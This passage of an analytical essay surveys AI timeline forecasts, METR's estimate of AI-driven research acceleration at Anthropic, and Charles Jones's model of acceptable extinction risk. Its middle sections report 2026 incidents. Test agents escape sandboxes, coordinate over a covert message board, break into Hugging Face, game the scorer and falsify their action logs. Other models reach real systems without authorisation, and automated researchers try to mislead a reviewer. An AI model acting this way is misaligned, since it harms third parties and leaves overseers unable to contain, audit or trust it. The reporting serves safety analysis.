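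Some important predictions have no score. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model was "aligned" until something goes wrong. Still, the authors published the figures, admitted the error and chose one of their less flattering averages, so their grade deserves more trust than the one Kurzweil gave himself.

### What other forecasters expected

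Most surveys of experts produced much later dates than AI 2027. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and their combined forecast was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, that date was 2060.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a somewhat easier milestone, an AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who expected this before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record on other questions. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a fully general one, which also has to assemble a model car.

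These dates can't be compared directly because each refers to a different achievement. They also predate METR's November report on Anthropic.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters at the start of 2025 generally expected higher benchmark scores than AI systems achieved. On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 88 per cent by the end of the year, and the best score was 81 per cent. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, concluded from more recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

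Whether AI has moved faster than expected therefore depends on who made the forecast and what it covered. Epoch AI also notes that people can agree about future test scores and disagree about the singularity, because some of them think the scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do work in general.

The boldest forecasts for 2025 mostly failed. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of scored forecasts, marks Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human as mostly false. It also includes a prediction, made with 60 per cent confidence, that an OpenAI model would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by the end of the year. No OpenAI model did so, but in September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem.

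The AI 2027 authors' own forecasts have moved in both directions:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year |
| December 2025 | A new model puts automated coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
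| November 2026 | The authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

The December row comes from The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, which reported the change as a delay to the "doom timeline". The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed much of that delay, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly further. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a date that moves by several years within 12 months is too unstable to plan around.

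### Time horizons and the Epoch index

Much of the case for early dates relies on METR's time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. Time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. METR later found that its modelling assumptions had inflated the most recent values by up to 20 per cent, and other estimates now put the doubling time at about four months.

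In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview fails half the time on tasks of some length at or above 16 hours, and warned that its test tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. METR needs plenty of tasks that a system fails to estimate this length. If the system completes nearly everything, the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks, and a single extra success can add many hours.

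The Epoch Capabilities Index is less likely to run out of hard tasks, because it combines many benchmarks and Epoch AI can add harder ones. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The pace has stayed roughly the same, with a rise of about 16 points a year between GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026. Progress in public models therefore accelerated once, in 2024, and has been steady since, whereas an intelligence explosion requires progress that keeps accelerating.

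The companies' own figures suggest that AI's role in AI research has grown more recently. Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, though people still supervised that work and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In September OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still had to intervene in more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. In November OpenAI rated a newer version of Astra "High" for its ability to improve AI, according to *2027* by the blogger The Random Archivist.

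None of these figures measures how much AI speeds up research, because AI could lead a quarter of the tasks and still save little time if those tasks were easy.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, examined data on training, compute and models that Anthropic had not released, and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

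The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was and could explain the lower figure.

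How fast AI progress appears depends heavily on whether unreleased models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models make that hard to believe. The gap between public and internal models may be why Epoch's index looks steady while Anthropic's looks faster, though the two also cover different companies.

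METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. Even so, researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

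Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Employees gave them with little thought, and finishing individual tasks 12 times as fast doesn't make the whole company 12 times as fast.

There are good reasons to think even the doubling is too high. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. METR found no convincing evidence of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the project.

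Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the findings but argued that the details would give competitors a roadmap for going faster. That reason is plausible, but it also suits Anthropic commercially. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR's access depends on the company's goodwill.

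Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. In August Anthropic had found no such sustained doubling. On 2 November it told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently, and by 10 November it was treating the threshold as met in its filing, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which cites Gizmodo. The policy also counts expected acceleration, so the filing doesn't prove that the rate had already doubled.

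### The forecasters who changed their minds in November

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is a larger effect than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because some progress comes from buying more compute. For example, if software and compute each contributed half of the progress, software research would have to go 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

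By this measure, events are five months ahead of AI 2027. The scenario's authors expected more from AI than almost anyone, and in August even the most aggressive of their forecasts, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November. But this comparison covers only one effect at one company, whereas the earlier one, which gave 65 per cent, also covered revenue, benchmarks and compute across the industry.

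The updated AI 2027 forecast is that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both estimates draw on several methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures for automated work gives late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028.

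The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running the authors' older model many times and keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate. Those runs were so unlikely under the model that the model itself may be wrong, which would make them a poor guide to what comes next. The authors accept that it was wrong but could not establish why.

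Others have moved in the same direction, though not all as far. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the report, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. He also thinks they should have updated their views months earlier, since the companies had been describing the acceleration.

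Mother Jones points out that these forecasters belong to a small community (Cotra and Christiano are married) and that outsiders still dispute many of their premises. Several of the forecasters also changed their forecasts in response to the same report. If METR's estimate turns out to be 1.3 instead of 2, much of the November revision will lose its basis. This will quite likely become clearer soon, because self-reinforcing acceleration should show up in the next few models.

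### Naam's workplace data and Marcus's objection

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the forecasters are extending the wrong curves. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. On real research work, AI handles much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend implied, so the gap is widening.

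His explanation is that benchmark tasks need answers a computer can mark as right or wrong. Real work includes unclear instructions, missing information and results that only an expert can judge. This difference seriously weakens any forecast that turns a benchmark horizon directly into a date for automated research.

Naam's evidence has two weaknesses as an argument against acceleration. Researchers may give better systems harder work, so the success rate could stay flat while the systems improve. METR also found that Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from AI that assists people, which doesn't need to complete long tasks unsupervised. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable figures, so his evidence and METR's come largely from different sources. Both could be right if AI is speeding up research considerably but is still far from able to do it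 alone. In that case, a superhuman AI researcher would take longer than the November forecasts suggest.

The psychologist Gary Marcus compared AI 2027 to a Netflix thriller and called its narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent. The story does become much more speculative after its first two years, and a vivid plot can make a chain of uncertain steps feel likely. But the early chapters made predictions that could have proved badly wrong, and most of them came true, either on time or late. Marcus has also made a checkable forecast that, by the end of 2025, no single system would complete more than four tasks from a list he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Such lists are more useful than arguments about genre because both sides have to agree in advance on what would prove them wrong.

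### The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematics has produced the most spectacular recent results. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, argues from them that the singularity has begun, since AI now produces new knowledge and some of that knowledge helps to build better AI. He acknowledges that experts have not checked several of the results. Their status at the end of November was:

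| Result | Produced by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that very large matrices take fewer steps to multiply than the best earlier methods needed | OpenAI, October | Independent mathematicians have written up the argument and extended it |
| The factors of RSA-260 and RSA-896, two very large numbers | The AI agent Devin, and an Anthropic engineer with Claude, September | Anyone can check them by multiplication |
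| Six papers on number theory, cryptography and other fields | Google's Cogentic system | No outside expert has checked them |
| A proof that VP and VNP differ, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem | Anthropic and OpenAI separately, November | Claimed |
| A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers since 1859 | An Anthropic mathematician with Claude, November | Claimed |

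The matrix result is the strongest evidence in the table because it is new mathematics that other people have examined. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω steps for very large n, and mathematicians try to find the lowest possible exponent ω. The school method has an exponent of 3, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. The previous record of about 2.37 reduced that factor to about 5.2, and the new limit of 9/4 reduces it to about 4.8. This is a large step, since people had recently made only tiny improvements, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that AI can only recombine what people already know.

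The factorizations are certain, but the Riemann proof would be far more important if it is correct. To factor the numbers, Claude adapted decades-old software to run on up to 2,048 graphics processors, which saved engineering work but didn't produce a new factoring method. In August, Anthropic had announced only a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis and stated that it had not proved it. The claimed proof may take months to check, because long proofs can contain errors that experts are slow to find.

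Even correct proofs provide limited evidence about self-improvement, because a computer can quickly check a formal proof but not whether an expensive experiment is worth running. The matrix result may not make AI cheaper to run either, since earlier record-setting methods were faster only for matrices far larger than those AI systems use. Google's claimed factoring method would likewise be far too slow in practice to threaten encryption.

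## The dangers of a rapid transition and the AI incidents of 2026

Faster AI research in 2027 wouldn't necessarily be dangerous. Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion would increase the risk: capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt, people could lose oversight and control of AI systems, and whoever has the best systems could escape the usual checks on power. Chan and colleagues give no probabilities, and nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the case rests mostly on reasoning about how these harms could arise. But there is now some direct evidence for loss of control, because AI agents attacked real organisations during several cybersecurity tests in 2026.

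### Why speed could increase the danger

AI would speed up some threats more than the defences against them. It could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, deliver and administer a vaccine. Suppose that designing either one takes 24 months and producing the vaccine takes another 12. If AI made design ten times as fast, it would take 2.4 months, but production would still take 12. In those 12 months, an attacker could design five more viruses instead of half of one.

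The order of advances also matters, because AI that can help with biological weapons might arrive before developers have adequate safeguards against misuse. Chan and colleagues expect a smaller gap between attack and defence in cybersecurity, where both are mostly digital, although slow human procedures can still delay defenders.

Control could weaken because people would do less of the research. They would have fewer chances to notice problems and would gradually lose the expertise to fix them. AI systems could check one another, but nobody knows how to make that reliable. A system with the wrong goals might then corrupt the training of its successors, or escape and keep running on computers that its developer doesn't control. Chan and colleagues think this could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction.

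Checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. A country could turn a small lead in military research into a decisive advantage, for example in cyberspace. Rivals who saw this coming might attack first, so the danger could begin before the intelligence explosion. Within a country, a small group with secret access to the best AI systems could use them to persuade key officials. Automating government work would also let someone seize power with fewer people's cooperation.

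Chan and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does so in general, which would give society more time. New technologies would still need experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval. AI could also speed up safety research, and could make the world more stable in areas where defence has the advantage. If AI capabilities spread quickly, no single group could dominate the others, but wider access would also put dangerous capabilities in the hands of more people who might misuse them.

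### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

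According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data and passwords. They later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports that none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

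Staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But of the 533 that had spent at least four hours on it before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

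About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. OpenAI had switched off the public version's safeguards for the test. The agents divided up the work, and one of them handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

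### What the agents were trying to achieve

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods as they put more effort into a task.

METR found from the agents' written reasoning that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early coverage, such as Fortune (2026), had described them as searching Hugging Face for the answers to the test. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had also read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had found each flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such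 check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags, without attacking anyone.

Reward hacking means getting a reward in a way the developer did not intend. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the internal model had reinforced attempts to cheat by probing the test system, and that these attempts became more common during the run. It also thinks the unauthorised messages began because agents it had trained to cooperate on some tasks carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

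The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's data showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained false entries. In the cases that METR examined, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, and the false entries were small tests. Trying to fool the scorer is less alarming than a plan to deceive OpenAI's staff would be, but the staff rely on the same records.

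### How OpenAI found out

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its tests, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
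| 13 July | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |

OpenAI therefore took nine days to discover that it was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI found out when it requested the cancellation of passwords its agents had used and learned that they had already been cancelled. By then the attack was over. Many of the agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine.

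Someone at OpenAI had seen the warning signs about six weeks before the attack, but the people who handled the outage in July did not know how important those signs were. Chan and colleagues expect this kind of human delay to slow defenders even in cybersecurity. OpenAI also had a system that monitors agents' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has used hindsight to make its monitoring better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

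The investigation itself shows how hard oversight has become. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading full time would need more than 30 years to finish them. METR therefore delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR did not notice the model lying but could not rule it out. METR's findings about the agents' motives are therefore less certain than its counts of messages.

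METR also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information, though METR states that any other removals important to the conclusions are noted in the report.

### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that these cases involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding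 with an outside testing company had left the test environment connected to the internet.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed, so the true rate was higher than that search had suggested.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported another case in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a mistaken connection can't explain these actions.

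These differences affect how incidents can be prevented. If a system attacks a real company because it mistakes the company for part of a simulation, it may behave well once the testers fix their setup, but one that recognises it is breaking its instructions and continues needs better training or closer supervision. OpenAI's transcripts contain clear examples of the second problem.

### Containment failure without hostility

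The incidents are strong evidence that containment can fail for ordinary reasons. A wrong setting, an unknown software flaw or a warning that doesn't reach the right person can be enough, especially when an agent is pursuing a goal nobody intended. Such failures don't require superintelligence. The agents found previously unknown security flaws, which takes considerable skill, but they also misunderstood the scoring and disrupted one another's work.

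The investigators also did not find hostility to people. According to Fortune, Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told readers that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is only partly reassuring, since a system can do serious harm without malice.

The incidents also can't show how often AI agents misbehave in ordinary use. The developers had asked these systems to hack, with weaker safeguards than usual, and OpenAI had given many of them impossible tasks. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and perhaps the last one. Calling it a major warning shot seems fair, but calling it perhaps the last is a prediction about more capable systems, for which the attack alone provides little evidence.

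### Safeguards and risk ratings

Some of the most reassuring evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its existing safeguards. After the attack, OpenAI built a new test of how often agents try to compromise the systems around them. The instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100.

That is a large improvement, but it may not be enough when a company runs a huge number of agents. One in a thousand is still 20 agents out of 20,000, and the main message board in July began with a single agent. Safeguards therefore also have to stop one agent's discovery from spreading to the rest.

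Developers' risk ratings are less reassuring. OpenAI warned in August that its Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities, and in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) it gave GPT-6 Astra that rating, the highest on its scale. In November it rated a newer version's ability to improve AI "High", one level lower, which suggests OpenAI did not think the model had reached the most dangerous level of self-improvement.

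But these ratings measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to do it, and developers rate their own models. A rating also comes too late to warn the public if the model causes harm before its release. OpenAI had never intended to release the main model in the July attack.

### Whether AI can speed up safety research

A rapid transition would be less dangerous if AI sped up safety research as much as it sped up everything else. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI could do such research. Working at Anthropic, they used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers, which tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small AI models, including deception, privacy violations, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs).

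Five automated researchers worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. Each test measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed, and the score was the geometric mean of three to five tests. A geometric mean penalises uneven results, so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on one test and 10 per cent on another would score 30 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent an ordinary average would give.

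The automated researchers reduced all ten problems. The best methods closed from 26 per cent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking. They also improved results on tests that the automated researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, though other abilities may have suffered.

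Human safety researchers submitted ideas for seven problems, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison was unequal, because the 28 people had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic therefore treats the result as a reason to have AI find promising methods and people refine them.

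Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker system can make a stronger one safer, which would be essential in an intelligence explosion. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. It closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive, but it doesn't show that people could use today's AI to make a superintelligence safe, because the stronger model was only two points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Sonnet 5 chose its methods using the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score.

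The method also needs a test for each problem and enough quick experiments to make progress. Neither was available for the July attack, because OpenAI built its test for that behaviour only afterwards and many of the agents had been working for days. Reducing reward hacking in a small model during half-hour experiments is much easier than preventing it in a powerful agent on a long task. Chen and colleagues themselves worry that safety could improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

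The automated researchers cheated too, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the researcher scored the same model again to try to get a better result by chance, but in some it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from an attempt they had identified as cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that a system trying harder to avoid detection could do much more damage.

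*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that undetected mistakes could be a problem even without deliberate cheating. If people correct the errors they notice, training may leave mainly the ones they miss. Copies of the same AI may also share the same blind spots. Five reviewers who each miss 20 per cent of dangerous errors would all miss the same error about once in 3,000 cases if their mistakes were independent, but once in five if their mistakes were identical. In the second case, their agreement would also make people more confident in the wrong answer.

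### What earlier writers feared

Containment has proved harder than some earlier arguments suggested. Vinge's imagined prisoners had to win over their guards with helpful advice, but the agents of 2026 escaped without persuading anyone. They also cooperated across separate tests, a danger easy to overlook if you imagine a single machine, as Good did.

In other respects the danger matched earlier warnings. Bostrom argued in 2012 that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as resources, because these help with almost any goal. Some of the agents in the July attack stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. The attack also fits von Neumann's concern about speed, since the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in about a day, and OpenAI took more than a week to realise that they were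 its own.

The harm fell far short of the worst predictions. The agents caused a serious security breach, but nobody has reported deaths or a lasting escape. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the internal model, so people could still regain control. Good's fear of extermination and Vinge's fear of a takeoff within hours concern much more capable machines, and no incident in 2026 tested whether people could stop such machines. The incidents also provide almost no evidence about the third danger, that a government or company could use AI to escape the checks on its power.

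## Charles Jones's model of how much risk the benefits justify

Whether to go ahead with AI depends on the potential benefits as well as the danger. In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), first released as a working paper (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs the two in one calculation. In his model, AI makes the economy grow much faster, but each year of using it carries some chance of human extinction, and society chooses how long to run it. Jones calls his risk figures made up, and uses the model to find out which assumptions matter most.

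### The rule for stopping

Let g be the growth rate with AI and δ (delta) the yearly chance of extinction. After T years of using AI, consumption per person has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once and that the survivors then consume the same amount forever. Society chooses the T that gives the highest expected utility, the economists' term for well-being.

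The comparison requires a value for life, so Jones uses v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. A typical American estimate puts a year of life at about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. In symbols, v = u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u(c) is the utility of consuming c and u′(c) is the extra utility from consuming slightly more.

One more year of AI has an expected cost of δ × v. With a 1 per cent risk and a v of 6, that is 6 per cent of consumption, while the benefit is 10 per cent growth, so society should carry on. But as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. This raises v until the cost equals the benefit, and society should stop when:

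v = g/δ

With 10 per cent growth and 1 per cent risk, society should stop when v reaches 10. If the risk is 2 per cent, it should stop at a v of 5, which means it should never start, because v is already 6.

### How fast extra consumption loses its value

The time it takes v to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If today's consumption is 1, then v = 6 + ln c, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 per cent a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), about 67 per cent. Society therefore accepts about a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. By comparison, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

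Many economists assume that extra consumption loses value faster than logarithmic utility implies, at a rate measured by risk aversion. Logarithmic utility has a risk aversion of 1, which means that doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar. With a risk aversion of 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter, and v = 7c − 1. This reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 per cent, so society runs the AI for about 4.5 years and has a 96 per cent chance of surviving.

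| Yearly risk of extinction | Value of v at which to stop | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | 140 years, 50% total risk | 11 years, 5% total risk |
| 1% | 10 | 40 years, 33% total risk | 4.5 years, 4% total risk |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 7 years, 10% total risk | 11 months, 1% total risk |
| 2% | 5 | never start | never start |

The rows for 1 and 2 per cent are in the paper, and the others follow from the same formulas. With logarithmic utility, the best choice is to run the technology for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, but not to run it if the risk is 2 per cent. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. In the top row, halving the yearly risk raises the total risk that society accepts from a third to a half, because society runs the safer technology for much longer.

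The acceptable risk also depends on how much a person consumes. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept the 2 per cent yearly risk that the average American refuses. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse even 1 per cent. Jones therefore expects poorer people to be more willing to accept the risk from AI, if they share in the growth.

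### Infinite consumption with a limited value

A singularity in the strictest sense would make consumption infinite. With logarithmic utility, that gain would justify any risk of extinction short of certainty, a result that Jones finds unappealing.

With a risk aversion of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. Utility is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if consumption rises tenfold, but it can never exceed 7. A singularity that carries a one-off extinction risk of p is therefore worth having only if 7 × (1 − p) is more than 6, so p must be below one in seven, or about 14 per cent.

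Even that overstates the acceptable risk, because it assumes that incomes would never grow without AI. In a fuller version of the model, the economy grows by 2 per cent a year anyway. This ordinary growth would provide half of the singularity's discounted benefit, so the acceptable risk falls to 7.1 per cent with a risk aversion of 2. With a risk aversion of 3, it is 2.6 per cent. An AI that raised growth to 10 per cent a year would justify a risk of 4.9 per cent with a risk aversion of 2, so infinite consumption would add only about two percentage points to the acceptable risk.

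*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which the danger builds up as the economy grows. If risk aversion is above 1, society should tolerate very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

### Longer lives

These limits rise sharply if AI also helps people live longer. Jones supposes that it cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable one-off risk rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent for fast growth, and from 7.1 to 30.4 per cent for a singularity.

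This is because extra years of life don't lose value in this model the way extra consumption does. The model discounts the future by 1 per cent a year on top of the death rate, so a life with a 1 per cent death rate is worth 50 years of today's well-being, and one with a 0.5 per cent death rate is worth about 67. A 25 per cent chance of losing those 67 years leaves an expected value of about 50, so halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 25 per cent even if nobody became richer.

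Kurzweil promises both abundance and much longer lives. In this model, longer lives provide nearly all the justification for taking a large risk, but they are the less certain benefit because medical trials are slow. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy quickly but medicine slowly should therefore accept a much lower risk than someone who expects it to transform both quickly.

### Whether future generations count

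Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the losses from delay and from extinction if those possible lives count fully. He calculated that every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives, which seems to be a reason to move as fast as possible.

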